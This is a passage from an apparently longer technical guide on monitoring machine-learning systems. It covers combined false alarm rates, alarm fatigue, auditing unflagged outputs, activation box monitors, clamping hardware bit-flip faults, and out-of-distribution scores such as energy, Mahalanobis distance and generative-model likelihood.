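### Many checks at once

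Most systems have more than one check, and their false alarms add up. If 50 independent checks each flag 0.1% of acceptable outputs, the chance that an acceptable output passes all of them is 0.999<sup>50</sup>, or 95.1%. The other 4.9% get at least one flag. With a million acceptable outputs a day, almost 49,000 would be flagged, though each check alone would flag only about 1,000.

Checks are rarely independent, but the combined false alarm rate of 50 checks at 0.1% each can't exceed 5%. It is lower when the checks tend to flag the same outputs, and falls to 0.1% if they always do, but then 49 of the checks catch no extra failures.

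A team that wants a combined false alarm rate of at most 0.1% can allow each of the 50 checks a rate of 0.002%. Such a low rate is hard to set from data, because under the conformal rule each check would need at least 49,999 acceptable past outputs before it could flag anything.

A system can also reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when two checks flag the same output. Suppose that in the earlier example a second check has the same recall and false alarm rate as the first, and that its errors are independent. Requiring both flags cuts false alarms from 9,999 a day to about 100. Recall falls from 90% to 81%, and precision rises from 0.9% to 45%. This is a very good tradeoff, but it depends on the errors being independent. If the second check measures almost the same thing as the first, an unusual but acceptable output will usually trigger both.

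*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for a similar problem. When hackers are a tiny share of users, responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

### Alarm overload

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine learning systems for products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and financial services. When discussing errors in data, the engineers most often raised the problem of alerts that went off while the model was performing adequately. Many of them had put an alert on every input and output column. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one critical alert in years. Another said that new colleagues "freak out" during their first week on call, so the team paired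 them with someone experienced. People got tired of the alerts and silenced them, which meant they could miss a real drop in performance.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a range check at Meta that notified an engineer whenever the share of filled-in values in a column dropped by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Some found that adjusting the threshold by hand improved precision, but this took months, and the best value differed greatly between data sets. The engineers eventually abandoned the check.

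Part of the problem was the number of columns. Meta's data sets can have tens of thousands of them, and three-sigma limits on 10,000 normally distributed columns would raise about 27 false alarms for every batch of good data. In addition, many of the data errors were real but harmless, because a model can lose an unimportant column and perform as well as before. The Meta team therefore counted a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it performed worse, for example with accuracy 5% below its average for the past week.

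Their replacement, GATE, groups columns that tend to rise and fall together. It calculates six statistics for each column, such as the mean and the share of filled-in values, and measures how many standard deviations each one is from its recent average. It then averages these distances within each group and compares the result with the most similar past days. A fault that affects many related columns therefore counts roughly once. In a test on Instagram data, GATE's precision averaged 2.1 times the baseline method's. The team's main measure was precision at the threshold that gives 90% recall, since engineers would not use a method that missed most failures.

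Doubling precision helps most when it is already fairly high. A rise from 40% to 84% makes most flags worth reading, while a rise from 0.9% to 1.9% still leaves 98% of them false.

Both papers describe practice before 2024, and the interviews cover only 18 people, some of whom the researchers found through their own contacts. More recent work on alarm overload comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's computers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on using AI to filter and rank alerts. It reports persistent gaps in testing these methods under working conditions, so it is unclear how much they reduce the overload on analysts.

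Teams can also suppress false alarms by writing exceptions into the rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of security detection rules. Each exception may be sensible when written, but it will also suppress the alarm for a real failure that later matches it.

A team with too few reviewers to examine every flag will find more failures by starting with the most suspicious flags than by taking them in order of arrival. Suppose the reviewers in the example can examine 500 flags a day. They will find four or five failures on average if they pick 500 at random from the 10,089, but about 61 if they take the 500 with the most suspicious scores, assuming the normal distributions in the table. Reviewing only the 500 most suspicious flags has the same effect as raising the threshold until the check produces 500 flags a day.

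Axelsson doubted that people would keep responding to alarms if half of them were false. He cited research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would stop trusting the device at that rate. He noted that nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

### When the fallback is worse

Automating the response to flags avoids reviewer fatigue, but the software also acts on the false alarms. Suppose the system in the example replaces every flagged output with the answer of a simpler model, which is wrong 2% of the time. It makes 10,089 replacements a day, and about 202 of the new answers are wrong. Adding the 10 failures that the check missed gives 212 errors a day, compared with 100 without the check.

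Replacing flagged outputs with a fallback reduces the number of errors only if the flagged outputs are wrong more often than the fallback is on the same cases. Here 0.9% of the flagged outputs were wrong, and the fallback is wrong on 2% of those cases, so replacing them adds errors. Replacement could still do good if the errors it removes are more harmful than the ones it introduces.

The fallback may do well in most cases but have a much higher error rate on the flagged ones. During the city's heat wave, the check flagged a correct forecast of 860 MW because demand was unusually high. If the software had fallen back on the previous day's demand, and that day had been mild, the replacement would have been far too low.

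Two of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed said that false alarms can lower a system's overall accuracy by making it reject its main model's predictions too often and fall back on simpler models. Meta faced a similar tradeoff in deciding whether to release models retrained on new data. If a check blocks too many new models, the old one stays in use and becomes outdated, but if it blocks too few, a broken model goes live.

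In machines that move, a false alarm can itself be dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind. The loss from a false alarm in the formula then includes the chance of a crash, and the threshold with the lowest total loss may let more failures through.

### Thresholds for unknown failures

Every calculation so far has assumed that the engineers know what scores failures receive. They can measure this for failures they have already seen, but they also want the check to work on kinds they haven't seen.

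*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* tested how much this matters for monitors of image classifiers. It used three collections of small images, two neural networks for each collection, and four ways of scoring how trustworthy a prediction looks, which made 24 monitors. It tested each one against nine sources of error, which it calls threats, for a total of 216 combinations. Three threats were images of things the classifier had never learned to recognise, three were changes to brightness, sharpness or resolution, and three were attacks that alter an image to fool the classifier.

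For each combination, the researchers chose the threshold using four different sets of examples:

- ordinary images only, including those the classifier got wrong
- ordinary images and examples of the threat the monitor would face
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

They then tested how well each threshold separated wrong predictions from right ones on new ordinary images and new examples of the one threat.

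Thresholds chosen using examples of the coming threat did best. This is the least realistic case, because engineers who had such examples would normally train the model on them. Researchers often evaluate monitors in a similar way, by splitting one set of test data into a part for tuning and a part for testing. Published results may therefore be better than a monitor would achieve against an unforeseen threat.

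Using examples of eight threats to set a monitor's threshold didn't reliably help it detect a ninth. Whether the eight threats improved the threshold or made it worse depended on the measure that the researchers used to choose it. The two measures were F1, which combines precision and recall, and the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of acceptable outputs that the monitor accepts. When the researchers used the better measure for each set of examples, thresholds chosen with ordinary images alone had a higher g-mean than those chosen with ordinary images plus the eight threats. The two were statistically indistinguishable on F1. The paper suggests that very different threats spread the monitor's scores too widely for one threshold to suit them all.

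In 116 of 864 early experiments, using F1 produced a threshold that rejected every prediction in the test. This can happen when the examples contain far more failures than a real system would produce. If 80% of the examples are failures, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.89. The researchers therefore balanced the numbers of right and wrong predictions before using F1.

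They also tested a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, a common convention in the field. It did worse than tuning by g-mean on both combined measures. It would also be unusable in the example with a million outputs a day, where it would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day. Tuning by g-mean has the same problem, because the g-mean doesn't account for how rare failures are. For the check in that example, the threshold with the best g-mean has a false alarm rate of 3.6%, or about 36,000 false alarms a day.

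The study is good evidence that a threshold depends on the failures used to set it. Its statistical tests compare how often one set of examples beat another, so they don't show how many more failures a team would miss. It also covers only image classifiers.

An earlier study, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019), used a similar design to test detectors of unfamiliar images. It set each detector's threshold with one collection of unfamiliar images and tested the detector on another. Detectors looked much better when the same collection was used for both steps. On larger, more realistic images, the accuracy of the methods then available was close to that of random guessing.

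### Auditing what the check let through

In the example, a team that reviews only flagged outputs would find 90 failures and 9,999 false alarms whether the check had missed 10 failures or 10,000.

Some teams have nothing like the city's meters to reveal missed failures later. One engineer whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed got feedback on predictions at least two weeks late, and sometimes never. Another had spent two to three years building a process for people to label live data. User complaints are a poor substitute, because users don't report mistakes they don't notice. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops also expected people to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they were unhappy.

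The alternative is to review a random sample of the outputs that the range check did not flag. If a share *r* of these unflagged outputs are failures, the chance of finding none in *n* independent reviews is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *n* × *r* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. So if reviewers find no failures in *n* outputs, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate among unflagged outputs is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

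Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 unflagged outputs and find nothing wrong. The failure rate among all unflagged outputs could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 missed failures a day. Since the range check caught 90 failures, its recall could be anywhere from 3% to almost 100%.

In the example, 10 of the 989,911 unflagged outputs are missed failures. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would need about 297,000 random checks, which would take about 9,900 hours at two minutes each. These figures apply if the draws are independent, for instance from a stream of outputs over many days. Reviewers who sampled a single day's outputs without repeats would need about 256,000 checks, more than a quarter of the unflagged outputs.

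Reviewers also miss failures. If they recognise only 80% of the failures they look at, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. Sampling more outputs won't reveal a kind of failure that reviewers can't recognise at all.

Small audits are much better at finding large problems. If a new fault spoils 1% of unflagged outputs, a random check of 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one example. A team that spent ten hours a day on these checks would probably learn of such a fault on the first day, even if every monitored quantity stayed within its limits.

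A team can also plant known failures and count how many the check flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, its recall for failures of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. This takes far less work than 297,000 reviews, but it gives no information about kinds of failure that the team didn't think to plant.

### Sampling by risk

Reviewers can find more failures by checking more often where failures are likely. Suppose that 6 of the 10 missed failures are among the 2% of unflagged outputs (about 19,800) with scores closest to the threshold. A random check in this group is 30 times as likely to find a failure as a random check across all unflagged outputs, so about 9,900 checks give a 95% chance of finding one.

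The team has to correct for this uneven sampling when it estimates the total number of missed failures. It counts each failure found as one divided by the chance that its output was sampled. If reviewers check one in 10 outputs near the threshold and one in 1,000 elsewhere, a failure near the threshold counts as 10 and any other failure counts as 1,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as every output has some chance of selection, but it can be far off on a given day. This plan takes about 2,950 checks and has a 47% chance of finding at least one of the six failures near the threshold, but only a 0.4% chance of finding one of the other four. Finding one of those four would raise the estimate by 1,000.

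Using the score that triggers flags to choose which outputs to audit also tends to miss the failures that the score doesn't detect. A forecast from the stuck temperature feed can fall in the middle of the expected range, so an audit that concentrates on forecasts near the limits would rarely include it. A team could instead prioritize outputs where a failure would do the most harm, such as a wrong dose in a reply about medicine, or outputs affected by a recent change, such as new software or a new group of users. It could also prioritize outputs on which a second, independently built model disagrees. Each of these choices still relies on a guess about where failures will occur, so part of every audit should be random.

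## Range checks on a network's internal values

A classifier can only return one of the classes it learned in training, so one trained on handwritten digits will label a photograph of a shoe as a digit. A check on the label can't catch this, because every label the classifier can return is valid. But the shoe may produce unusual activations inside the network, and engineers can set limits on those too.

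A network computes its activations in layers, each taking the previous layer's activations as input. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, proposed a monitor for the layers near the output. They assumed that activations in these layers are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes.

### The box monitor

The monitor needs a trained network and labelled data, usually the data that trained the network. For a single layer, the method has four steps:

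1. Run the network on the data. For each class, record the layer's activations for every input that the network classified correctly.
2. Group each class's recordings into clusters. The software starts with one cluster and adds more until another would make the groups only slightly tighter.
3. For each cluster, store the smallest and largest activation of each unit. With two units these limits form a rectangle, and with more units they form a box with one dimension per unit.
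4. When a new input arrives, let the network predict its class. Reject the prediction if the activations lie outside every box for that class.

The example in *Outside the Box* has a layer of two units and one cluster per class. Four inputs of class A gave the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for class A therefore spans 0.30 to 0.52 for the first unit and 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. Five inputs of class B gave a box spanning 0 to 0.04 for the first unit and 0.27 to 0.39 for the second.

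Suppose the network predicts class A for a new input with activations (0.40, 0.52). The monitor rejects the prediction because 0.52 is above the second unit's limit of 0.51. It would also reject a prediction of A for an input with activations (0.02, 0.30), which are typical of class B but not of class A.

Suppose the network predicts class A for an input whose activations are (0.31, 0.50). Both are within their limits, so the monitor accepts the prediction, even though the point is in an empty corner of the box. The nearest recorded point is about 0.05 away, while the rejected point at (0.40, 0.52) was about 0.02 from one.

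The corner is empty because the limits apply to each unit separately and ignore how the units vary together. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, illustrate this problem with two units whose activations normally rise and fall together. If one is high and the other is low, the combination can be far from all the training data even though each value is within its range. A box for 40 units has about a trillion corners, so a few thousand training images leave almost all of them empty.

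### What a rejection proves

Henzinger and colleagues state that their monitor never rejects an input used to build it, because the boxes contain all the recorded activations.

The second applies once the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction, because a correctly classified input outside the boxes would enlarge them. So if the monitor rejects a prediction, the input does not belong to the predicted class.

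Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that, although activations outside a converged box prove the predicted class wrong, the prediction can still be wrong when the activations fall inside. They suggest running a different detector alongside the monitor to catch novel inputs whose activations fall inside a box.

Convergence is a strong assumption, and no finite set of examples can confirm it, because the next input could set a new extreme. In practice, a rejection is evidence of an error, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much data was used to build the boxes.

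### A confidence threshold is also a box

Many classifiers end with softmax, a step that makes their probabilities sum to one. A common check rejects a prediction if the probability of the chosen class is below a threshold, such as 0.9.

A box monitor can check a network's output layer. For example, the box for class A could accept probabilities from 0.9 to 1 for A and set no limits for the other classes. Engineers choose the limit by hand, so this box needs no training data. It misses a novel input when the network gives that input a probability close to 1, as often happened in Henzinger and colleagues' tests on pictures of clothing.

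### The experiments

To test the monitor on novel inputs, the researchers trained networks on some of the classes in an image dataset and withheld the rest. For example, a network might be trained on the digits 0 to 4 and tested on all ten, so it would have to label every 7 as one of the five digits from its training. They did this with MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and German traffic signs, and varied the number of training classes.

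The confidence threshold did poorly when the network was trained on only a few classes. Monitoring more layers of the digit network raised more flags, and most of the additional flags were correct. When the network was trained on many of the digits, monitoring only its last hidden layer was enough.

To simulate convergence, the researchers also added test images of the known classes to the data used to build the boxes. This eliminated the false alarms, as the first proposition guarantees, because the monitor can't reject images used to build it. With the larger boxes, the monitor often still caught almost as many novel inputs as before, which is a more informative result.

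The traffic signs were harder because each class had fewer than 1,000 training images. The researchers used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10% to compensate. In a separate test with five known and five novel digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. But larger boxes also let more novel inputs through, as loosening any other limit does.

The monitor takes little compute to run. It compares each watched activation with two stored numbers per box, and the storage doesn't grow with the amount of training data. On a laptop, checking 10,000 digits across several layers took about two seconds. Clustering the training data took 159 seconds, but engineers only have to do it once.

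The researchers also tried a tighter shape they called an octagon. It adds limits on combinations of each pair of units, so it can cut off empty corners of the box. On the digits it took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes. Boxes on four layers still caught more novel inputs and raised fewer false alarms than octagons on one layer.

### Why many units raise false alarms

Each side of a box runs from the smallest to the largest past value, so a new acceptable input has a 2/(*m* + 1) chance of falling outside that range, where *m* is the number of inputs used to build the box. The monitor rejects the prediction if any unit is out of range, so false alarms add up across units.

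The digits have about 6,000 training images per class, and the monitor uses one box per class on a layer of 40 units, so the false alarm rate is at most 40 × 2/6,001, or 1.3%. With 500 images per class and 512 units that vary independently, the monitor would reject 87% of acceptable inputs. Real units are correlated, which lowers the false alarm rate, but clustering raises it because each box then contains fewer images.

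One remedy is to extend every range by a small constant margin at both ends, as in the monitor that Cheng and colleagues describe. A margin of 0.01 would be enough to accept the point at (0.40, 0.52) in the earlier example. But it would also widen class B's range of 0 to 0.04 by half, so a constant margin affects some units much more than others.

Another remedy is to tolerate a few violations. Cheng and colleagues describe a monitor by Hashemi and others that sets each unit's limits at a chosen number of standard deviations from its mean, and flags an input only if more than a set number of units are out of range. Suppose a layer has 40 independent, normally distributed units with three-sigma limits. About 10% of acceptable inputs will break at least one limit, but only about 0.02% will break more than two. The improvement is smaller if the units are correlated, because one unusual input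 can push several of them out of range at once. A monitor that tolerates two violations will miss a novel input that pushes only one or two units out of range, however extreme their values.

### Boxes with a resolution

Engineers must also decide how finely to cluster the data. Large clusters leave empty space inside the boxes, while small ones make the boxes so tight that they reject ordinary inputs. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) measure how much space the smaller boxes cover. They divide the single large box around all the data into equal cells and calculate the share that the smaller boxes touch.

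Their example has five points in two clusters. One contains (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0), and the other contains (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around all five points runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on the first axis and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the second. Since there are five points, each side is divided into five, which makes 25 cells. The box around the first cluster touches four cells and the box around the second touches three. The coverage is 7/25, or 0.28, so clustering has removed most of the space that the single box would have accepted.

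Wu and colleagues also build boxes for the network's mistakes. If a new input lies in both a box of correct predictions and a box of wrong ones, the monitor returns "uncertainty". This flags some wrong predictions that the original monitor would accept, but only those that resemble mistakes in the training data. Their digit network was right on 99.76% of its 60,000 training images, so these boxes must be built from only about 144 mistakes across all ten digits.

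The monitors were tested on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. With coarse boxes, they raised very few false alarms but missed a great many failures, even though clothing looks nothing like digits. Finer clusters greatly reduced the misses. In most cases the monitors began to reject more ordinary digits only at the finest settings, which suggests that the coarse boxes contained a lot of unused space.

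### Newer box monitors

More recent monitors replace the yes-or-no test with a score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) counts how many limits an input breaks in the closest box of the predicted class. A second version adds up how far the values lie outside their limits. Engineers can set a threshold on the score.

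Counting violations allows much smaller clusters. The method uses about √*n* clusters for a class with *n* training images, so 500 images give 22 clusters of about 23 images each. At that size, an ordinary new image has roughly a 2/24, or 8%, chance of breaking each unit's limits. With 512 units, it would break the limits of about 43 in its own cluster's box. A monitor that rejected images for a single violation would therefore be useless, but one that counts violations can still distinguish an image with 43 from one with 150.

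If the network is unsure of the class, the score can also be an average over all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities. The table gives results for this averaged count on a standard type of image network. The familiar images come from the collection the classifier was trained on, and the unfamiliar ones come from other collections, some very different ("far") and some similar ("near"). The false alarm rate is the share of familiar images that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

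| Familiar images | AUROC, far | False alarm rate, far | AUROC, near | False alarm rate, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.945 | 20% | 0.907 | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.887 | 42% | 0.800 | 58% |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.948 | 23% | 0.836 | 58% |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.951 | 22% | 0.786 | 66% |

These results are competitive with other detectors, and on far images the method ranked first in three of the four collections. But for a system that produces a million acceptable outputs a day, even a 20% false alarm rate would mean 200,000 false alarms a day. The test also counts every familiar image as acceptable, even those the classifier gets wrong, so it measures how well the monitor detects unfamiliar images rather than errors.

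Near images are harder to detect because they share textures and shapes with the familiar ones. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added earlier layers to the monitor for CIFAR-100, it got better at detecting far images but worse at near ones.

The method also works on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, though this test again used images. On two transformers that classify ImageNet pictures, the averaged count had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.83 for near images. The best of the other detectors tested scored 0.80 and 0.79.

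### Clamping hardware faults

Limits on activations can also catch hardware errors, which can occur even on familiar inputs. A high-energy particle can strike a chip and flip a bit in a number it is processing, and the effect depends greatly on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.75 into 49,152, while flipping the number's lowest bit turns it into about 0.7505.

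*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presented Ranger, a method that limits how large a network's internal values can get. Ranger runs part of the training data through the network and records the largest value at each activation function, the step that computes a unit's activation from its inputs. It then adds operations that reduce anything larger to that maximum. This doesn't recover the correct value, but it usually makes the error small enough for the network to tolerate.

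The placement of the clamps affects how much of an error they remove. In one of the paper's examples, a fault changes a value from 2 to 1,026 between two activation functions with limits of 10 and 1,000. Clamping only at the activation functions reduces the value to 1,000. Ranger also applies the first limit to simple steps that follow the first function, such as taking the largest of several values, because their correct results can't exceed 10 either. This reduces the value to 10.

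Chen and colleagues flipped random bits in eight networks and counted how often a fault changed the result. For six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the average share of faults that did so from 14.92% to 0.44%. For a network that steers a car, the share of faults that moved the steering angle too far fell from 24.98% to 0.49%. In one case, a fault changed the angle from about 157° to −46°, and Ranger restored it to within half a degree of the original.

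The clamps added about 0.5% to the computation and did not lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. For one classifier, only 5 of 50,000 new images exceeded a limit when there was no fault. This is close to the number expected from the rank argument. The classifier had 13 limits based on 186,056 images, and its activations could go out of range only at the upper end, so the expected number is at most 50,000 × 13/186,057, or about 3.5. Ranger raises far fewer false alarms than a box monitor because it uses one limit for a whole layer and all classes, rather than two limits for every unit in every cluster.

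The tests used only ten inputs per network and one fault per run in the main experiments. They also left out faults in the last layer, where clamping didn't help, and faults that crashed the program.

### Faults that stay within the limits

A clamp has no effect on a faulty value that is still in range. If the limit is 10, a fault that changes 2 to 9 goes uncorrected. Chen and colleagues accept this because a larger error at one step usually causes a larger error in the result, and networks tolerate most small errors.

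Ranger was less effective on a second steering network, where it reduced the rate of harmful faults only from 20.42% to 7.35%. The network's final step converted its result to an angle in radians, which could turn small errors into large ones. A version retrained to give the angle in degrees was more accurate and more resistant to faults.

Results for image networks may not carry over to language models. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites evidence that errors spread differently in transformers than in image classifiers. Still, protection against hardware faults can work well for language models. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) protected only the critical layers of seven language models. This reduced silent errors, which are faults that change the output without warning, by 92.92%, with an average overhead of 3.42%.

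The position of the flipped bit also matters in language models. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports 500 injected faults for each bit position. Flips in the lowest 13 bits did almost no harm. Flips in the middle bits mostly caused errors the system could detect, and silent errors stayed between 0.3% and 1.15%. The top two bits were the most sensitive.

According to *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), a flipped bit can produce infinity or NaN, which spreads through the model. In the 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit of 1.5 gives NaN. A clamp can handle infinity but may let NaN through, for the same reason that some range checks do, so the software should test for NaN separately.

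Some units in language models normally have very large activations, which makes it harder to choose a limit. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes one in OPT-125M, a small language model, that reaches about 6 while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. A single limit for the layer would have to allow 6, so it would miss a fault that raised a neighbour from 0.2 to 5. Separate limits for each unit would catch this fault but would cause more false alarms.

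The large activation also magnifies faults in the model's weights, the stored numbers that multiply activations. If a fault changes a weight by 0.5, the error in the result is 0.5 times the activation. That is 0.1 for an activation of 0.2, but 3 for an activation of 6. A limit on the activation would not detect this fault, because the activation itself is normal.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each token to choose the next, so a fault that changes one token can change the rest of the answer, even if every later calculation is correct. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three language models on 13 tasks and found that the models were more vulnerable while reading the prompt and producing the first token than later. They suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results before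 continuing. This can catch a fault that leaves every activation in range, provided that the fault changes the token and doesn't affect both runs in the same way.

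## Scores of how unusual an input is

An OOD detector turns a whole input, such as a photograph with thousands of pixel values, into one score and compares it with one threshold, whereas a box monitor compares each activation with its own limits. Engineers can set the detector's threshold like any other, for example from the scores of past acceptable inputs. It's harder to find a score that reliably differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

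Most scores reuse a classifier the team already has. The classifier first computes features, which are the activations of the layer just before its output. It then uses the features to compute one number per class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Confidence and energy

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the class that the classifier chooses. For *K* classes with logits *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>*K*</sub>, the largest being *f*<sub>max</sub>, it is

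*p*<sub>max</sub> = exp(*f*<sub>max</sub>) / [exp(*f*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*f*<sub>*K*</sub>)].

The detector flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this score on both wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs. A digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, so the probabilities were misleading at face value. But the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits, so the score still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

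The maximum softmax probability measures how far the chosen class is ahead of the others. A high value doesn't mean the input resembles that class, because the classifier has no option for "none of these". *Igeood* (2022) adds that softmax probabilities are usually "spiky", which makes them less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing this probability with the energy,

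*E* = −log[exp(*f*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*f*<sub>*K*</sub>)].

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so the detector flags energies above a threshold. The energy is at most log *K* below −*f*<sub>max</sub>, so it mostly measures the largest logit. The table compares the two scores for three inputs, with thresholds of 0.9 for the probability and −8 for the energy.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Flagged by |
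|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936 | −4.07 | energy only |
| 14, 11, 10 | 0.936 | −14.07 | neither |
| 14, 13.9, 10 | 0.520 | −14.65 | probability only |

The first two inputs have the same maximum probability because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and adding 10 to every logit leaves those unchanged. The energy falls by 10. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for classifying plant diseases, also notes that softmax discards the absolute size of the logits while energy keeps it. The third input could be an ordinary photograph that fits two classes about equally well.

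Liu and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 classifier had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number. The energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. They also show that log *p*<sub>max</sub> = *E* + *f*<sub>max</sub>. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower *E* and a higher *f*<sub>max</sub>, so the two effects partly cancel in the softmax score.

Their argument that familiar inputs should have low energy is weaker. They point out that training raises the logit of the correct class, which lowers the energy. But the usual training loss depends only on differences between logits. If the first class is correct, the loss is the same for the first two inputs in the table, although their energies differ greatly. The loss therefore doesn't determine the energy by itself, and the support for the score comes mainly from experiments.

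### Distance from the training data

Other detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. With a single feature, engineers could count standard deviations from the mean, as they do for three-sigma limits. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many features and allows for the way they vary together. Its square is

*D*² = the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of (*z* − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*z* − *μ*<sub>*c*</sub>),

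where *z* is the list of features, *μ*<sub>*c*</sub> is their average for class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. The detector flags large distances.

Suppose a class has two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. A box with limits at −3 and 3 for each feature accepts both (2, 2) and (2, −2). The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first point and 8.9 for the second, because the features normally rise and fall together. The distance can therefore flag points in the empty corners of the box, which a box monitor accepts.

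*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) computes the Mahalanobis distance at several layers and combines the results with weights fitted by logistic regression. Fitting the weights requires examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the weights may suit some kinds of unfamiliar input better than others. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version that ignored the classes worked as well as the original, which suggests that the distance measures something other than the classifier's confidence.

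The Mahalanobis distance works best if each class forms a single cluster around its mean. If photographs of cars form two clusters, one for front views and one for side views, the mean may lie in the gap between them. An input near that mean would then have a distance near zero even though no training image is close to it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this by measuring the distance to actual training examples. It scales each list of features to length one, and the score is

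*d*<sub>*k*</sub> = the distance from the scaled features to their *k*-th nearest neighbour in the training data.

Using the *k*-th neighbour instead of the nearest makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. The scaling turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), so the score doesn't depend on the features' overall size, which can affect energy.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold for this score from the distances among a set of reference inputs, using almost the same rule as a conformal check. But if the network was trained on those reference inputs, new inputs may lie further from them than the reference inputs lie from each other. The false alarm rate would then be higher than the one the team chose.

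### The likelihood puzzle

A generative model seems to offer a more direct test, because it is trained to assign a high probability density, or likelihood, to data like its training data. The score is log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the density the model assigns to input *x*. The detector flags inputs with low scores.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this can fail badly. They trained a model called Glow on one set of images and measured the likelihood it assigned to another. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

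| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 dimensions. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension therefore adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit doubles the likelihood. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would flag pictures of animals and vehicles before pictures of house numbers.

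The house numbers had higher likelihoods across the whole distribution, so a few extreme images couldn't explain the result. The same thing happened with two other types of generative model. Glow showed the problem throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have helped. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Unfamiliar data can have a higher average likelihood than the training data partly because some datasets vary less than others. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a model has learned it perfectly. Unfamiliar data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1 would fall near the peak of the curve, where the density is highest, so their average likelihood would be higher. Nalisnick and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Glow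 and attributed the gap to the location and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

### Typical sets

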